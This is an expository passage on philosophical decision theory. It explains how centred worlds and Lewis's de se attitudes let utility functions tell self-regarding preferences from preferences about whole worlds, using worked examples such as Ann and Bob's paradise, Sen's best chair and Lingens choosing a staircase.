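# Centred worlds and self-regarding preferences: how decision theory tells "paradise for me" from "paradise for you"

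## Possible worlds, utilities and the marked individual

A centred world is a possible world together with one individual in it and one time, which stand for "me" and "now". Philosophers devised centred worlds to describe what people believe and want about themselves. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and preferences, uses them for the same purpose. Ann and Bob may each want paradise for themselves. They want the same thing in the sense that each could say "I want to be in paradise", but they are rivals if paradise has room for only one. Unlike a ranking of whole worlds from best to worst, a ranking of centred worlds specifies which individual is "I".

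In *Propositional Objects* (1968), W. V. Quine marked a point in a possible world to describe what a frightened cat wants. David Lewis marked an individual instead in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), and applied the idea to decision theory. Both started from a theory of possible worlds without marks, which is still the usual way to set out a decision.

### Worlds without a mark

A possible world is a complete way things could be. It includes every fact about the past, present and future, and leaves out only which inhabitant is "me" and which moment is "now". Lewis took other possible worlds to be concrete things, as real as the actual one, while Quine built his out of sets of numbers. As Lewis remarked, most uses of possible worlds work equally well on either view, and the calculations of decision theory are among them.

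In this theory a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The proposition that it rains in Lisbon on Friday is the set of all worlds in which it does, and to believe it is to believe that the actual world is in that set. One proposition implies another when every world in the first is also in the second. But "2 + 2 = 4" and "123 + 456 = 579" are both true in every possible world, so the theory treats them as the same proposition, although a child may believe the first and doubt the second. Lewis admitted that he did not know how to treat such ignorance properly and set it aside, on the hunch that the problem is independent of questions about the self.

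An agent seldom knows which world is actual, so it divides its credence among the possible worlds. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, and the credences in all the worlds add up to 1. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true. Utility measures how much the agent wants a given world to be actual. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the worlds that might result, of each world's utility multiplied by its probability if the agent performs the act. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

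Suppose Ann is about to leave the house and gives rain a credence of 0.3. She slightly dislikes carrying an umbrella and strongly dislikes getting soaked.

| | It rains (0.3) | It stays dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the umbrella | 7 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Ann leaves it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

The first total is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7 and the second is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, so Ann should take the umbrella. If her credence in rain fell below 2/9, she should leave it. Each of the four cells represents many worlds that differ in ways Ann does not care about this morning.

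Only one person in those worlds could be the woman who gets soaked, and Ann knows that she is that woman. We can therefore treat her preference about herself as a preference about what the world is like, and the table works without specifying which person is Ann.

### Quine's cat

In Quine's example, a dog is chasing a cat, and the cat wants to get on to a roof. As Lewis retells it, the first suggestion is that the cat wants the class of all worlds in which he is on that roof, and fears the class of all worlds in which the dog has him. But some possible worlds contain many similar cats, dogs and roofs. In one of them, a cat like this one sits on a roof like this one, while another cat, just as much like him, is in a dog's jaws. If nothing settles which of the two he is, that world belongs to both classes, and the cat wants and fears the same thing.

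Pairing each world with a point of space and time inside it solves this problem. The resulting centred world is centred on a cat when the point lies inside the cat. The cat then wants the class of centred worlds whose centre is a cat safe on a roof, and fears the class whose centre is a cat in a dog's jaws. The world with two cats that caused the problem still appears in both classes, but it has a different centre in each, so no centred world belongs to both.

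If the cat is named Tib and wants the worlds in which Tib is on a roof, the two-cat world falls into only one class, even without the mark. This requires a fact about which cat in a merely possible world is Tib, and Quine seems to have wanted to avoid depending on such facts. Lewis was willing to depend on them, within limits, but still found that names were not enough. He imagined two gods who know every proposition true of their world but do not know which of the two gods they are.

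Quine eventually abandoned the theory for a divided one, in which the objects of some primitive attitudes are patterns of stimulation and the objects of all other attitudes are linguistic. Lewis objected to this division because beliefs and desires work together to cause behaviour. Describing how they do so requires keeping track of the logical relations between their objects, which is hard when the objects are of different kinds.

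### Wanting as a relation to a property

Lewis therefore took properties to be the objects of all attitudes. For him, a property is the set of all possible beings, actual or not, that have it. To believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is to want to have a property. Wanting to be healthy fits this description directly. Wanting the world at large to be different fits with a small adjustment. For example, someone who wishes that a certain glue dissolved in acetone wishes to have the property of inhabiting a world where it does.

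Any proposition can be replaced by a property without losing information. The matching property is that of inhabiting a world where the proposition holds. No two propositions share a matching property, because different propositions are different sets of worlds, so there is a world where one holds and the other fails. An inhabitant of that world has the property that matches the first proposition and lacks the property that matches the second.

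Not every property can be replaced by a proposition. Some inhabitants of the actual world are healthy and others are not, so no set of whole worlds corresponds to the property of being healthy. Lewis also gives the example of wishing to be a poached egg, an ordinary one that does not walk or talk. On his view, there is no possible world in which he is a poached egg, so if the object of the wish were a proposition, it would be the empty set, the proposition true at no world. The property of being a poached egg is not empty, though, because many eggs have it.

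A set of centred worlds amounts to a property, so it makes little difference which one we use. A centred world can be written as a triple (w, i, t) of a world w, an individual i in it and a time t. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the correspondence in both directions. Any property F corresponds to the set of all triples in which i has F at t in w. Any set of triples corresponds to the property that exactly those individuals have at those times in those worlds. The second direction requires every set of triples to count as a property, however arbitrary, and Lewis accepted this.

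The triple must include a time because people can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are. Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake all night wondering what time it is. He knows who and where he is, and he knows that he spends the night of 13–14 February 1978 this way, but at 3:49 he does not know that it is 3:49. On Lewis's analysis, a momentary stage of the man lacks this knowledge, because it cannot tell which of the night's stages it is.

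The resulting preferences are of three kinds, each with a Latin name. A preference is de dicto ("about what is said") if it concerns what the world is like, regardless of who one is in it, such as the preference that someone be in paradise. It is de re ("about the thing") if it concerns a particular individual, such as the preference that Ann be in paradise, which Bob can have as easily as Ann can. It is de se ("about oneself") if it concerns oneself as oneself, such as the preference that I be in paradise.

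Ann's wish that Ann be in paradise and her wish that she herself be there usually come to the same thing in practice, so they are easy to confuse. A case that Lewis takes from the philosopher David Kaplan shows the difference. A man watches someone in reflecting glass and sees that the person's trousers are on fire, without noticing that he is looking at himself. He believes de re, of the man he is watching, that his trousers are on fire, but he does not yet believe de se that his own are. Suppose he also wishes that the man in the glass would get to some water. This wish is about himself, but because he doesn't realize that, it will make him shout a warning when he should be running to the water.

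Lewis held that a de re belief consists of a state of mind together with facts about the believer's relation to the object, rather than being a further belief in the head. The man at the glass ascribes to himself the property of watching someone whose trousers are on fire, and it is a fact about the street, outside his state of mind, that he is the person he is watching. In general, a de re belief requires some such acquaintance with its object, meaning a causal connection of a kind suited to carrying information, like those we have with our friends, the famous dead, or the driver of the car ahead.

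People can differ in their de se preferences even when they favour the same worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A wants to lead, B wants to follow, and both favour the worlds in which A leads and B follows. They still behave differently, and one can predict how from the property each wants to have, which is leading for A and following for B.

### Desirability over centred worlds

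Lewis asked what happens to decision theory when all attitudes are de se, and answered "very little". The agent spreads credence over centred worlds instead of worlds and assigns utilities to them, and the rest of the theory stays the same.

The credences come first. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, a paper on the philosophy of physics, describes someone who is certain what the world w is like and who also knows that it contains, at time t, two copies of him, A and B, which he cannot tell apart from the inside. If he is equally unsure which he is, he gives 0.5 to the centred world with A at the centre and 0.5 to the one with B there. An ordinary distribution over worlds would put the whole 1 on w and record no uncertainty at all. (The even split is an assumption about this person's credences; the definition of a centred world does not require it.)

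A centred utility function then assigns a number u(w, i, t) to each centred world, and it may assign different numbers to two centres in the same world. Lewis gives the rule for desirability in words, as a matter of integrating the utilities over a region, weighted by probability. In symbols, for any property X,

D(X) = Σ P(w, i, t | X) · u(w, i, t),

where P(w, i, t | X) is the probability that one is i, at t, in w, given that one has X, and the sum runs over all centred worlds.

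An example with two worlds and two cats, Tib and Tab, shows how this works. In world 1 the dog chases both cats, Tib gets to a roof and the dog catches Tab. In world 2 the dog loses interest and both cats shelter from the rain under a hedge. Just before the chase, one of the cats cannot tell which world it is in or which cat it is, and gives each of the four combinations of world and cat a credence of 0.25. Being Tib in world 1 has utility 10, being Tab in world 1 has utility 0, and being either cat in world 2 has utility 6.

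Given only that it lives in world 1, the cat is equally likely to be Tib or Tab, so the desirability of living there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The desirability of living in world 2 is 6. The property of being a cat that will reach a roof has a desirability of 10, because only one centred world fits it. World 1 is therefore the less desirable world to live in, even though it is the only one that contains what the cat wants most. Naming the cat does not help either, because "Tib reaches a roof" is true throughout world 1 and nowhere else. If the cat does not know whether it is Tib, that proposition has the same desirability as world 1, which is 5.

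In this larger scheme, an ordinary proposition is a set of centred worlds that includes, for each world, either all of its centres or none. The set of centred worlds in which the dog loses interest is an ordinary proposition, because if it includes a world centred on Tib, it also includes that world centred on Tab and on the dog. The set in which one is on a roof is not, because it includes world 1 centred on Tib but not world 1 centred on Tab. The philosopher Andy Egan calls sets of the first kind "boring" and the rest "interesting". Chen quotes a formal version of the test from Dilip Ninan, on which a set p is boring if, for any world w and any inhabitants x and y of it, (w, x) is in p exactly when (w, y) is. If centres also include times, the same must hold for any two pairs of an inhabitant and a time.

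Utilities can be boring in the same way. Suppose an agent cares only about what the world is like, so that u has one value, u(w), at every centre of a given world. The probabilities of the centres in w, given X, add up to the probability of w given X, and the formula shrinks to

D(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w),

with the sum now running over worlds. This is the calculation that Ann did with her umbrella. A purely de dicto agent therefore loses nothing by moving to centred worlds and gains nothing either. In Lewis's terms the de se includes the de dicto as a special case, and the reverse is false.

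"Very little" is a fair description of how the formula changes, but it understates the change in what the formula applies to. A theory that once assigned one number to each world can now assign a number to each centre in it, so the same world can rank high at one centre and low at another. Changes of credence also need a fuller account than Lewis's single remark that they come about through perception. New evidence about which world is actual rules out some worlds and leaves the rest possible. But someone who is rightly certain at noon that it is noon must give up that certainty within the hour, even though he was not mistaken. Adam Elga's sleeping beauty puzzle, about a sleeper who wakes without knowing which day it is, has produced a long dispute over credences of this kind.

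When X is an act, we can evaluate it in two ways. The evidential method weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so an act is rated higher if it is a sign of something good, even if it doesn't cause it. The causal method weights each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it, and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The formula above is evidential because it uses probabilities "given X". The two methods agree in Ann's case because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor indicates it.

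### What a centre is

Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, tests the two usual accounts of what the mark in a centred world picks out, using variations on a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. The belief he then formed, "I am making a mess", should be true at a world centred on Perry and false at one centred on anyone else.

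Quine's points of space and time cannot distinguish two individuals if both can be in the same place at once. Liao imagines a conscious ghost who occupies exactly the same region as Perry but, unlike Perry, spills no sugar. Perry and the ghost have the same coordinates and therefore the same centred world, so on Quine's account the belief "I am spilling sugar" cannot be true for Perry and false for the ghost. Lewis had mentioned this problem in passing, with the example of two cats in the same place, and suggested marking an inhabitant instead of a point.

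Most later writers mark a lasting person together with a time, and attribute the practice to Lewis. Time travel causes a problem for this approach. An older Perry could return to the moment of the spill and stand elsewhere in the shop with his groceries intact. He would be the same person at the same time as the younger Perry, so the pair of person and time would not distinguish them. One could measure time by the traveller's own ageing instead of the calendar, but Liao replies with a world that contains only one person, who feels one unchanging pain for ever and has no ageing to measure. Combining person, place and time fails for a time-travelling ghost, who could occupy the same place as its younger self. Liao thinks the problem is general, because as long as the description of a centre omits some feature, two individuals could differ in that feature alone.

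That leaves two options. The first is for the description to list every feature an individual might have. But if a feature is a property, and a property is a set of possible individuals, as Lewis held, this is circular, because it explains individuals by properties and properties by individuals. The second is to take the centre to be a possible individual and not define it further. Liao prefers this option and thinks Lewis probably held it all along, with momentary stages of people as the individuals. Liao defends the lack of a definition, which can seem like giving up, by arguing that a person cannot learn from any description, however full, that he himself is the one who fits it, so we should expect description to leave something out.

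If the individual is a momentary stage, the time in (w, i, t) is redundant, because a stage exists at only one time. Including it is harmless and can help show which stage is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the triple as sufficient except in science-fiction cases like Liao's.

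## Two people who each want paradise for themselves

There are three possible worlds for Ann and Bob. In world 1, Ann lives in paradise and Bob lives outside it. In world 2, they swap places. In world 3, both live outside paradise and have tolerable lives. The table gives invented figures for how well each life goes as a whole, with 10 for a life in paradise.

| | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|
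| World 1 | 10 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 10 |
| World 3 | 4 | 4 |

### Four goals as functions

Someone who looks at this table could have many goals, but four are enough to show how preferences de se, de re and de dicto differ. Each can be written as a centred utility function u(w, i, t). A(w) is Ann's welfare in world w, and B(w) is Bob's. These welfare figures cover whole lives, so the time t doesn't affect any of the utilities.

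- "My welfare" is de se. Here u(w, i, t) = A(w) if i is Ann, and B(w) if i is Bob.
- "Ann's welfare" is de re. Here u(w, i, t) = A(w), whoever i is.
- "That someone be in paradise" is de dicto. Here u(w, i, t) = 1 if A(w) or B(w) is 10, and 0 otherwise.
- "Total welfare" is also de dicto. Here u(w, i, t) = A(w) + B(w), which assumes that one scale fits both lives.

The three worlds and two people make six centred worlds, and the functions have these values:

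| Goal | World 1, centre Ann | World 1, centre Bob | World 2, centre Ann | World 2, centre Bob | World 3, centre Ann | World 3, centre Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My welfare | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Ann's welfare | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Someone in paradise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Only "my welfare" has different numbers at two centres in the same world. For the other three goals, we could leave out the centre and write one number beside each world.

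Lewis nevertheless saw a similarity between the two kinds of desire. He compared a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. Both want to be in a good place, the crusader among the possible worlds and the snob within one of them.

A de se goal need not be selfish. Ann might want to be the one who gives up her place so that Bob can have it. This is a preference about herself as herself, and it ranks world 2 above world 1.

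### The same goal in two senses

Suppose Ann and Bob both have the goal "my welfare". With the individual fixed as Ann, world 1 has a value of 10, world 3 has 4 and world 2 has 0. With the individual fixed as Bob, world 2 has 10, world 3 has 4 and world 1 has 0. The same function therefore produces two opposite rankings. No single ranking of whole worlds could represent this shared goal, because it would have to put world 1 above world 2 for Ann and below it for Bob.

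If both instead have the goal "Ann's welfare", Bob ranks world 1 first, world 3 second and world 2 last, just as Ann does, and will give up his own place in paradise without bargaining. With "my welfare" they would have to bargain, but they could still agree on a fair coin toss between worlds 1 and 2. The toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to each of them, so both would take it over world 3, which is worth 4.

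"Having the same goal" can therefore mean having the same centred utility function or ranking the worlds in the same order, and either can occur without the other.

| Ann's goal | Bob's goal | Same function? | Same ranking of worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My welfare | My welfare | Yes | No |
| Ann's welfare | Ann's welfare | Yes | Yes |
| My welfare | Ann's welfare | No | Yes |
| Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | No | No |

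If Ann wants Ann's welfare and Bob wants Bob's, they disagree about which worlds are better exactly as they would if each wanted "my welfare". Their disagreement alone therefore does not show whether they share one goal or have two different ones.

Two people can also rank the worlds in the same order and still choose differently when there is risk. "Someone in paradise" and "total welfare" both rank worlds 1 and 2 equally, above world 3. Suppose the choice is between world 3 for certain and a coin toss that leads to world 1 on heads and, on tails, to a world where Ann and Bob both have welfare 0. The toss has an expected total welfare of 5, against 8 for world 3, so someone who cares about the total chooses world 3. Someone who cares only that there be a person in paradise chooses the toss, because it gives an even chance of a person in paradise and world 3 gives none.

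Lewis found the same ambiguity in belief, using a case of Perry's. A madman named Heimson believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume believed the same of himself, correctly. If they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong, because they inhabit the same world. Lewis concluded that each man instead ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. If Heimson persuades his psychiatrist, the psychiatrist also agrees with him, but doesn't think that he himself is Hume. Heimson agrees with Hume in the way Ann and Bob agree when each wants "my welfare", but he agrees with the psychiatrist in the way Ann and Bob agree when she wants "my welfare" and he wants hers.

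Perry had proposed that every belief has two objects, one for each kind of agreement. The first is a pair of an individual and a property, here Heimson and being Hume. Heimson shares this pair with the psychiatrist. The second is a rule that pairs any believer with that property, and Heimson shares this rule with Hume. Lewis granted that the proposal worked as well as his own but thought it needlessly complicated, because the rule and the facts about who holds the belief already determine the pair. He gave priority to what Heimson and Hume share because he thought the point of assigning objects to attitudes is to describe states of the head by what they cause.

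The two kinds of agreement help to predict different things. *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019) shows this by developing another of Perry's examples. Al and Betty are hiking when a bear starts to chase Al. Both want the bear to leave, and both know that it will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. Al rolls up and Betty does not. Al's belief "if I roll up, the bear will go" and Betty's belief "if you roll up, the bear will go" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but only Al's leads the person who holds it to roll up. Betty could instead think of Al by name or as the man in the red hat, and she would still have no reason to roll up herself.

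Ninan uses the case to argue against a combination of three assumptions about belief and desire: the object of a belief is a proposition that is true or false for everyone alike, anyone can in general believe any proposition, and we predict what people will do from rules that apply to anyone with the same beliefs and desires. Together these assumptions imply that if Betty had Al's belief and his desire, she would, other things being equal, roll up as he does. But Betty would have Al's belief simply by believing something that is true exactly when his belief is true, and no such belief would make her roll up. Lewis avoids this problem by letting the object of a belief be true for one person and false for another. Perry keeps propositions that are true or false for everyone, but predicts action from the second of his two objects instead.

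Beliefs that are not about oneself don't cause this problem. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, so he is inclined to go there. Diane can have a belief she would express in the same words, which would be true in the same circumstances as Carl's and would also lead her to go to Elmira. Ninan suggests that this is the general difference between beliefs about oneself and other beliefs, but calls it a plausible hypothesis rather than something the examples prove.

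Goals follow the same pattern. If Ann's goal is "my welfare" and Bob's is "Ann's welfare", they will vote for the same world, but at the gate to paradise Ann walks through while Bob holds it open. If both have the goal "my welfare", they vote for different worlds but make the same movement, since each tries to walk through the gate. We need the ranking of worlds to predict a vote, and the shared function to predict a movement from a rule that covers everybody.

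### What Ann's choices reveal

While Ann is certain that she is Ann, we cannot tell from her choices whether she wants "my welfare" or "Ann's welfare". She gives probability 0 to every centred world with Bob at the centre, so an act's desirability depends only on the utilities at her own centres. At those centres, both utility functions have the value A(w). Each act, including any gamble, therefore has the same desirability under both goals. The same is true of any two utility functions that differ only at centres the agent has ruled out.

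Suppose an accident has taken away Ann's memory. She knows the welfare figures and that she is either Ann or Bob, but cannot tell which. A stranger offers her a choice between world 1 and world 3, and her choice would give her no evidence about who she is. If p is her credence that she is Ann, "my welfare" gives world 1 a value of p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p. World 3 is worth 4 whoever she is. Under "Ann's welfare", world 1 is worth 10 and world 3 is worth 4, whatever p is.

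| Credence of being Ann | Choice if she wants "my welfare" | Choice if she wants "Ann's welfare" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World 1 (10 against 4) | World 1 (10 against 4) |
| 0.5 | World 1 (5 against 4) | World 1 (10 against 4) |
| 0.3 | World 3 (3 against 4) | World 1 (10 against 4) |

Even when Ann is unsure who she is, both goals can lead her to the same choice. With these figures, she picks world 1 under either goal at a credence of 0.5, and the goals lead to different choices only when p is below 0.4. An observer who sees her pick world 3 can rule out "Ann's welfare" whatever her credence, but one who sees her pick world 1 can rule out "my welfare" only if the observer knows that her credence is below 0.4.

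Picking world 1 at a credence of 0.3 would not prove she has the de re goal either, because both de dicto goals also favour that world. A further choice between worlds 2 and 3 at the same credence distinguishes them.

| Goal | World 1 or world 3? | World 2 or world 3? |
|---|---|---|
| My welfare | World 3 (4 against 3) | World 2 (7 against 4) |
| Ann's welfare | World 1 (10 against 4) | World 3 (4 against 0) |
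| Someone in paradise | World 1 (1 against 0) | World 2 (1 against 0) |
| Total welfare | World 1 (10 against 8) | World 2 (10 against 8) |

The pair of choices shows whether her goal is de se, de re or de dicto, but it is the same for both de dicto goals. We can tell those two apart by offering her the coin toss that might leave both people with nothing.

The de re goal is complicated because the woman choosing is in fact Ann. If she wants the best for the person she is, she wants the best for Ann, even if she doesn't know it. To keep the goals apart, we have to specify how she is thinking of Ann. Ninan's *Self-Location and Other-Location* uses a story of Quine's to explain how Lewis's account does this. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes he is a spy. He has also seen a grey-haired man on the beach, whom he knows as Ortcutt, the mayor, and believes is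 not a spy. They are the same man. If Ralph simply believed that Ortcutt was a spy and that he was not, no possible world would fit his beliefs. But Ralph is acquainted with Ortcutt in two ways, and holds each belief relative to one of them. The centred worlds that fit his beliefs contain two men, one whom the person at the centre saw in a brown hat and another whom that person saw on the beach.

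After her accident, Ann is likewise related to Ann in two ways. She might have heard about Ann from people who know her, and she also is Ann. On Lewis's account, a de se attitude is a de re attitude in which the relation to the object is identity. At a credence of 0.3, wanting the best for the woman she has heard about leads her to world 1, while wanting the best for the person she is leads her to world 3. In either case, an onlooker who knows her could truly say that she wants the best for Ann. In the tables, "Ann's welfare" means the welfare of the woman she has heard about.

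Ninan thinks Lewis's analysis works for belief but fails for some wishes. Suppose Bob wishes that he had never met Ann and that she were living happily in paradise. If he thinks of her as the woman he has met, the analysis requires every centred world that fits his wish to contain a woman he both has met and has never met. No such world exists, yet the wish makes sense. Ninan's remedy is to mark more than one individual in a world, so that each individual the agent is acquainted with has a representative there. In a world that fits Bob's wish, one of the marked individuals represents Ann, and she need not have met Bob in that world.

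### Two gods who want exactly their world

When Ann is sure who she is, a ranking of worlds matches her de se goal of being in paradise, because she also wants the worlds in which Ann is in paradise. Lewis used his two gods to refute the conjecture that anyone who wants to have a property thereby wants some proposition to be true. If the conjecture were right, that proposition could serve as the object of the desire, and we could do without de se desires.

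One god lives on the tallest mountain and scatters manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and hurls thunderbolts. Both know every proposition that is true of their world, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests this may be because they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. Both judge the whole world very good and want to inhabit it and no other, but neither cares much which god he is.

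Now suppose that one of them comes to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, in addition to everything he already wanted. If the new want were about worlds, its object would have to be a proposition that he did not already want to be true. But he already wants every proposition that is true at his world to be true and every other proposition to be false, so no proposition is left to be the object of the new want.

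Suppose that before the change, the god gives utility 1 to being either god in this world and 0 to being anyone in any other world. Afterwards he gives 1.5 to being the god on the tallest mountain and 0.5 to being the god on the coldest. If he has credence 0.5 in each of these possibilities, his world is still worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and every other world is still worth 0. The order of the worlds and the distances between them are unchanged, but he now prefers one centre to the other within his own world.

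It is fair to wonder whether this counts as a want, since nothing a god does could turn him into the other god. But it would make a difference to how he takes the news. If he learned that he was the god on the tallest mountain he would be pleased, and he would have been unmoved by the same news before. A utility function that includes only whole worlds cannot explain why he is pleased, because he has learned nothing about which world he is in. (Some philosophers hold that the gods could have changed places in a world otherwise just like this one, and they dispute that last step.)

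### Taking the best chair

Preferences about oneself have also caused difficulty in economics. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he will not go to it himself. In another, someone who prefers mangoes to apples leaves the last mango in the bowl, but is very pleased when somebody forces it on him.

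Sen calls preferences like the guest's "chooser dependent". The guest may be happy with the whole seating plan and still dislike having chosen the best place for himself. Sen therefore distinguishes the "culmination outcome", sitting in the chair, from the "comprehensive outcome", which also includes the act of choosing it. Sen also gives each person a separate preference relation for each possible chooser, so the guest has one set of preferences for when he chooses and another for when the host does.

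Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser Dependant" Preferences, and Attitudes de se*, objects to multiplying preference relations in this way because it lets one person have different preferences over the same things. Ferrante wants preferences to vary only with their content, and looks for the right content in Lewis's theory. To make the argument, Ferrante compares several descriptions of what might happen at the party, as considered by a guest named AS after Sen.

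"AS takes the chair" and "the host gives AS the chair" describe different events. If AS prefers the second, the description of the outcome only needs to include what happened before he sat down. It can also include the guests who have to make do with worse chairs. This is roughly how one would save an ordinary theory of preferences over outcomes, and Ferrante agrees that it works up to this point.

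But AS can also consider "AS takes the chair", "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the chair" and "I take the chair". Sen won that prize, so at the actual party all three descriptions pick out the same event, but the first has de re content, the second de dicto and the third de se. Ferrante expects AS to favour the prize winner's taking the chair over "I take the chair", since AS may think that whoever won the prize should have the best seat and still be embarrassed to claim it. Ferrante bases this on common sense, without any experiment, and admits that the comparisons involving the name are less clear.

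On this view, a description of the outcome that names the chooser still omits the fact that embarrasses AS, which is that he himself is AS. "AS takes the chair" describes the same event for every guest in the garden, and adding more detail about the event would not supply that fact. Making the object of the preference a property, that of having taken the best chair oneself, includes it.

A utility function with invented numbers shows what this adds. For each guest i, let u be 10 if the host led i to the best chair, 6 if i sits in an ordinary chair, and 3 if i took the best chair unasked. If Ann and Bob both have this function, each will leave the best chair alone, accept it from the host, and not mind if the other takes it, since an ordinary chair is worth 6 regardless of who has the best one. If the preference had to name the chooser, Ann would want Ann not to take the chair and Bob would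 want Bob not to take it, so they would need separate functions even though their manners are plainly the same. A single function on which each wants nobody to take the chair would not fit Sen's example, because Ann would then mind Bob's taking it as much as taking it herself, while Sen's guest is uncomfortable only about his own conduct.

The behaviour of a guest who knows who he is does not show that his preference is de se. He will make the same choices whether he wants not to take the chair himself or wants AS not to take it. The same was true of Ann when she was certain that she was Ann. An economist who wants only to predict where this guest will sit can use his name in the description of the outcome and predict just as well. Ferrante's proposal has an advantage when one rule has to cover many guests, or when a guest is unsure which of them he is.

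Ferrante also hopes to settle a dispute about method. Sen's examples seem to break the usual rules of consistent choice, because the guest turns down a chair that he would be glad to have. A defender of the rules can always reply that taking the chair and being given it are different options. Ferrante thinks this reply begs the question if its only purpose is to rescue the rules, and that critics also beg the question when they redescribe the options to attack the rules. Ferrante proposes deciding on independent grounds what the objects of preference are, and then testing the rules against them. Lewis's properties supply such objects, but they exclude very little, since for Lewis any set of possible individuals is a property. A theorist who adopts them still has to learn from how people behave at parties that the guest cares about properties such as "having taken the chair unasked".

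## A lost man choosing a staircase, and whether centres are needed

Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and cannot find his way out of a university library. Perry invented him to show that a man can read his own biography, and a full account of the building he is standing in, without learning who or where he is. In Lewis's version, Lingens must decide whether to go up or down. He has read that one amnesiac is lost on the sixth floor of the main library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and another on a low floor of the stacks at Widener, the Harvard library, where the way out is up. He has worked out that he is one of the two, but not which.

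Lingens wants to get out, but Lewis thought it too simple to describe this as a preference for worlds in which he gets out over worlds in which he does not. In some worlds one amnesiac finds the exit and another never does, and both men fit everything Lingens knows about himself. Lingens wants to be the man who finds the exit, so his preference, as with Quine's two cats, is between two individuals in the same world.

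### Eight cases in four kinds of world

Each of the two men goes up or down, and Lingens may be either man, so there are eight cases. Lewis calls a case good if Lingens gets out. The table keeps Lewis's case numbers but gives each kind of world its own row.

| What the two men do | Lingens is the man at Stanford | Lingens is the man at Widener | How many escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Case 1: good | Case 3: bad | 1 |
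| Stanford man up, Widener man down | Case 2: bad | Case 4: bad | 0 |
| Stanford man down, Widener man up | Case 5: good | Case 7: good | 2 |
| Both go up | Case 6: bad | Case 8: good | 1 |

The two cases in a row contain the same events and differ only in which man is Lingens. Case 1 is good and case 3 is bad, but as Lewis puts it, they are about 3000 miles apart within a single world. Which man he is matters to Lingens only when both men choose the same direction. When they choose different directions, either neither man escapes, as in the second row, or both do, as in the third.

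Lewis used the example against the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had argued that sets of worlds are the right objects for belief and desire in a theory of rational action. Stalnaker's agent considers several possible futures, and what he does partly determines which one becomes actual. His desires rank these futures, and his beliefs determine which are relevant. Lewis accepted this picture but denied that the alternatives always lie in different worlds.

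The options "I go down" and "I go up" do not match sets of whole worlds either. If Lingens goes down, he makes case 1, 3, 4 or 5 actual, and if he goes up, he makes case 2, 6, 7 or 8 actual. But cases 5 and 7 are in the same world, and he goes down in case 5 and up in case 7.

### What each staircase is worth

Let escape be worth 1 and staying lost 0, and let p be Lingens's credence that he is the man at Stanford. Suppose his choice of staircase gives him no evidence about where he is. Going down gets him out in cases 1 and 5, which together have probability p if he goes down, so going down is worth p. Going up gets him out in cases 7 and 8, so it is worth 1 − p. He should go down if p is above one half. The other man's choice doesn't affect these values, because it only moves probability between two cases that are equally good or equally bad for Lingens.

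Suppose Lingens instead cares about how many people escape, whoever they are. This goal is de dicto, and its utilities are the numbers in the last column of the table. Assume first that the other man's choice is independent of Lingens's, and let k be Lingens's credence that the other man escapes. The expected number of escapes is p + k if Lingens goes down and (1 − p) + k if he goes up. Since k appears in both totals, he should choose the same staircase as before. If p is 0.7 and the other man is tossing a coin, k is 0.5, and the totals are 1.2 and 0.8.

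The two goals come apart if the men's choices are linked. Suppose that both men have read the same books and reason in the same way, so that Lingens is certain they will choose alike. On the evidential method, his going down is then conclusive evidence that the other man goes down too. Only the Stanford man escapes if they go down, and only the Widener man if they go up. One person escapes in either case, so a Lingens who counts escapes is indifferent between the staircases, whatever p is. A Lingens who wants to get out himself still has a reason to choose, because going down is still worth p to him and going up 1 − p. (How two men with the same evidence should set p is a separate question, which comes up again with duplicates.)

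| | "That I escape" | "That as many as possible escape" |
|---|---|---|
| Other man's choice independent | Down p, up 1 − p | Down p + k, up 1 − p + k |
| Both sure to choose alike, evidential method | Down p, up 1 − p | Down 1, up 1 |
| Both sure to choose alike, causal method | Down p, up 1 − p | Down p + k, up 1 − p + k |

The causal method gives a different result for the number of escapes because Lingens's choice of staircase has no effect on what a man on the other side of the country does. The method holds the other man's choice fixed, so k again appears in both totals and cancels. If p is 0.7 and Lingens thinks it equally likely that both men will go down or both will go up, the totals are 1.2 and 0.8, as with the coin. These totals include combinations that Lingens is certain will not occur, such as the two men going in opposite directions. A defender of the causal method accepts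 this, because the totals are meant to compare what Lingens's own act would bring about with everything else held fixed.

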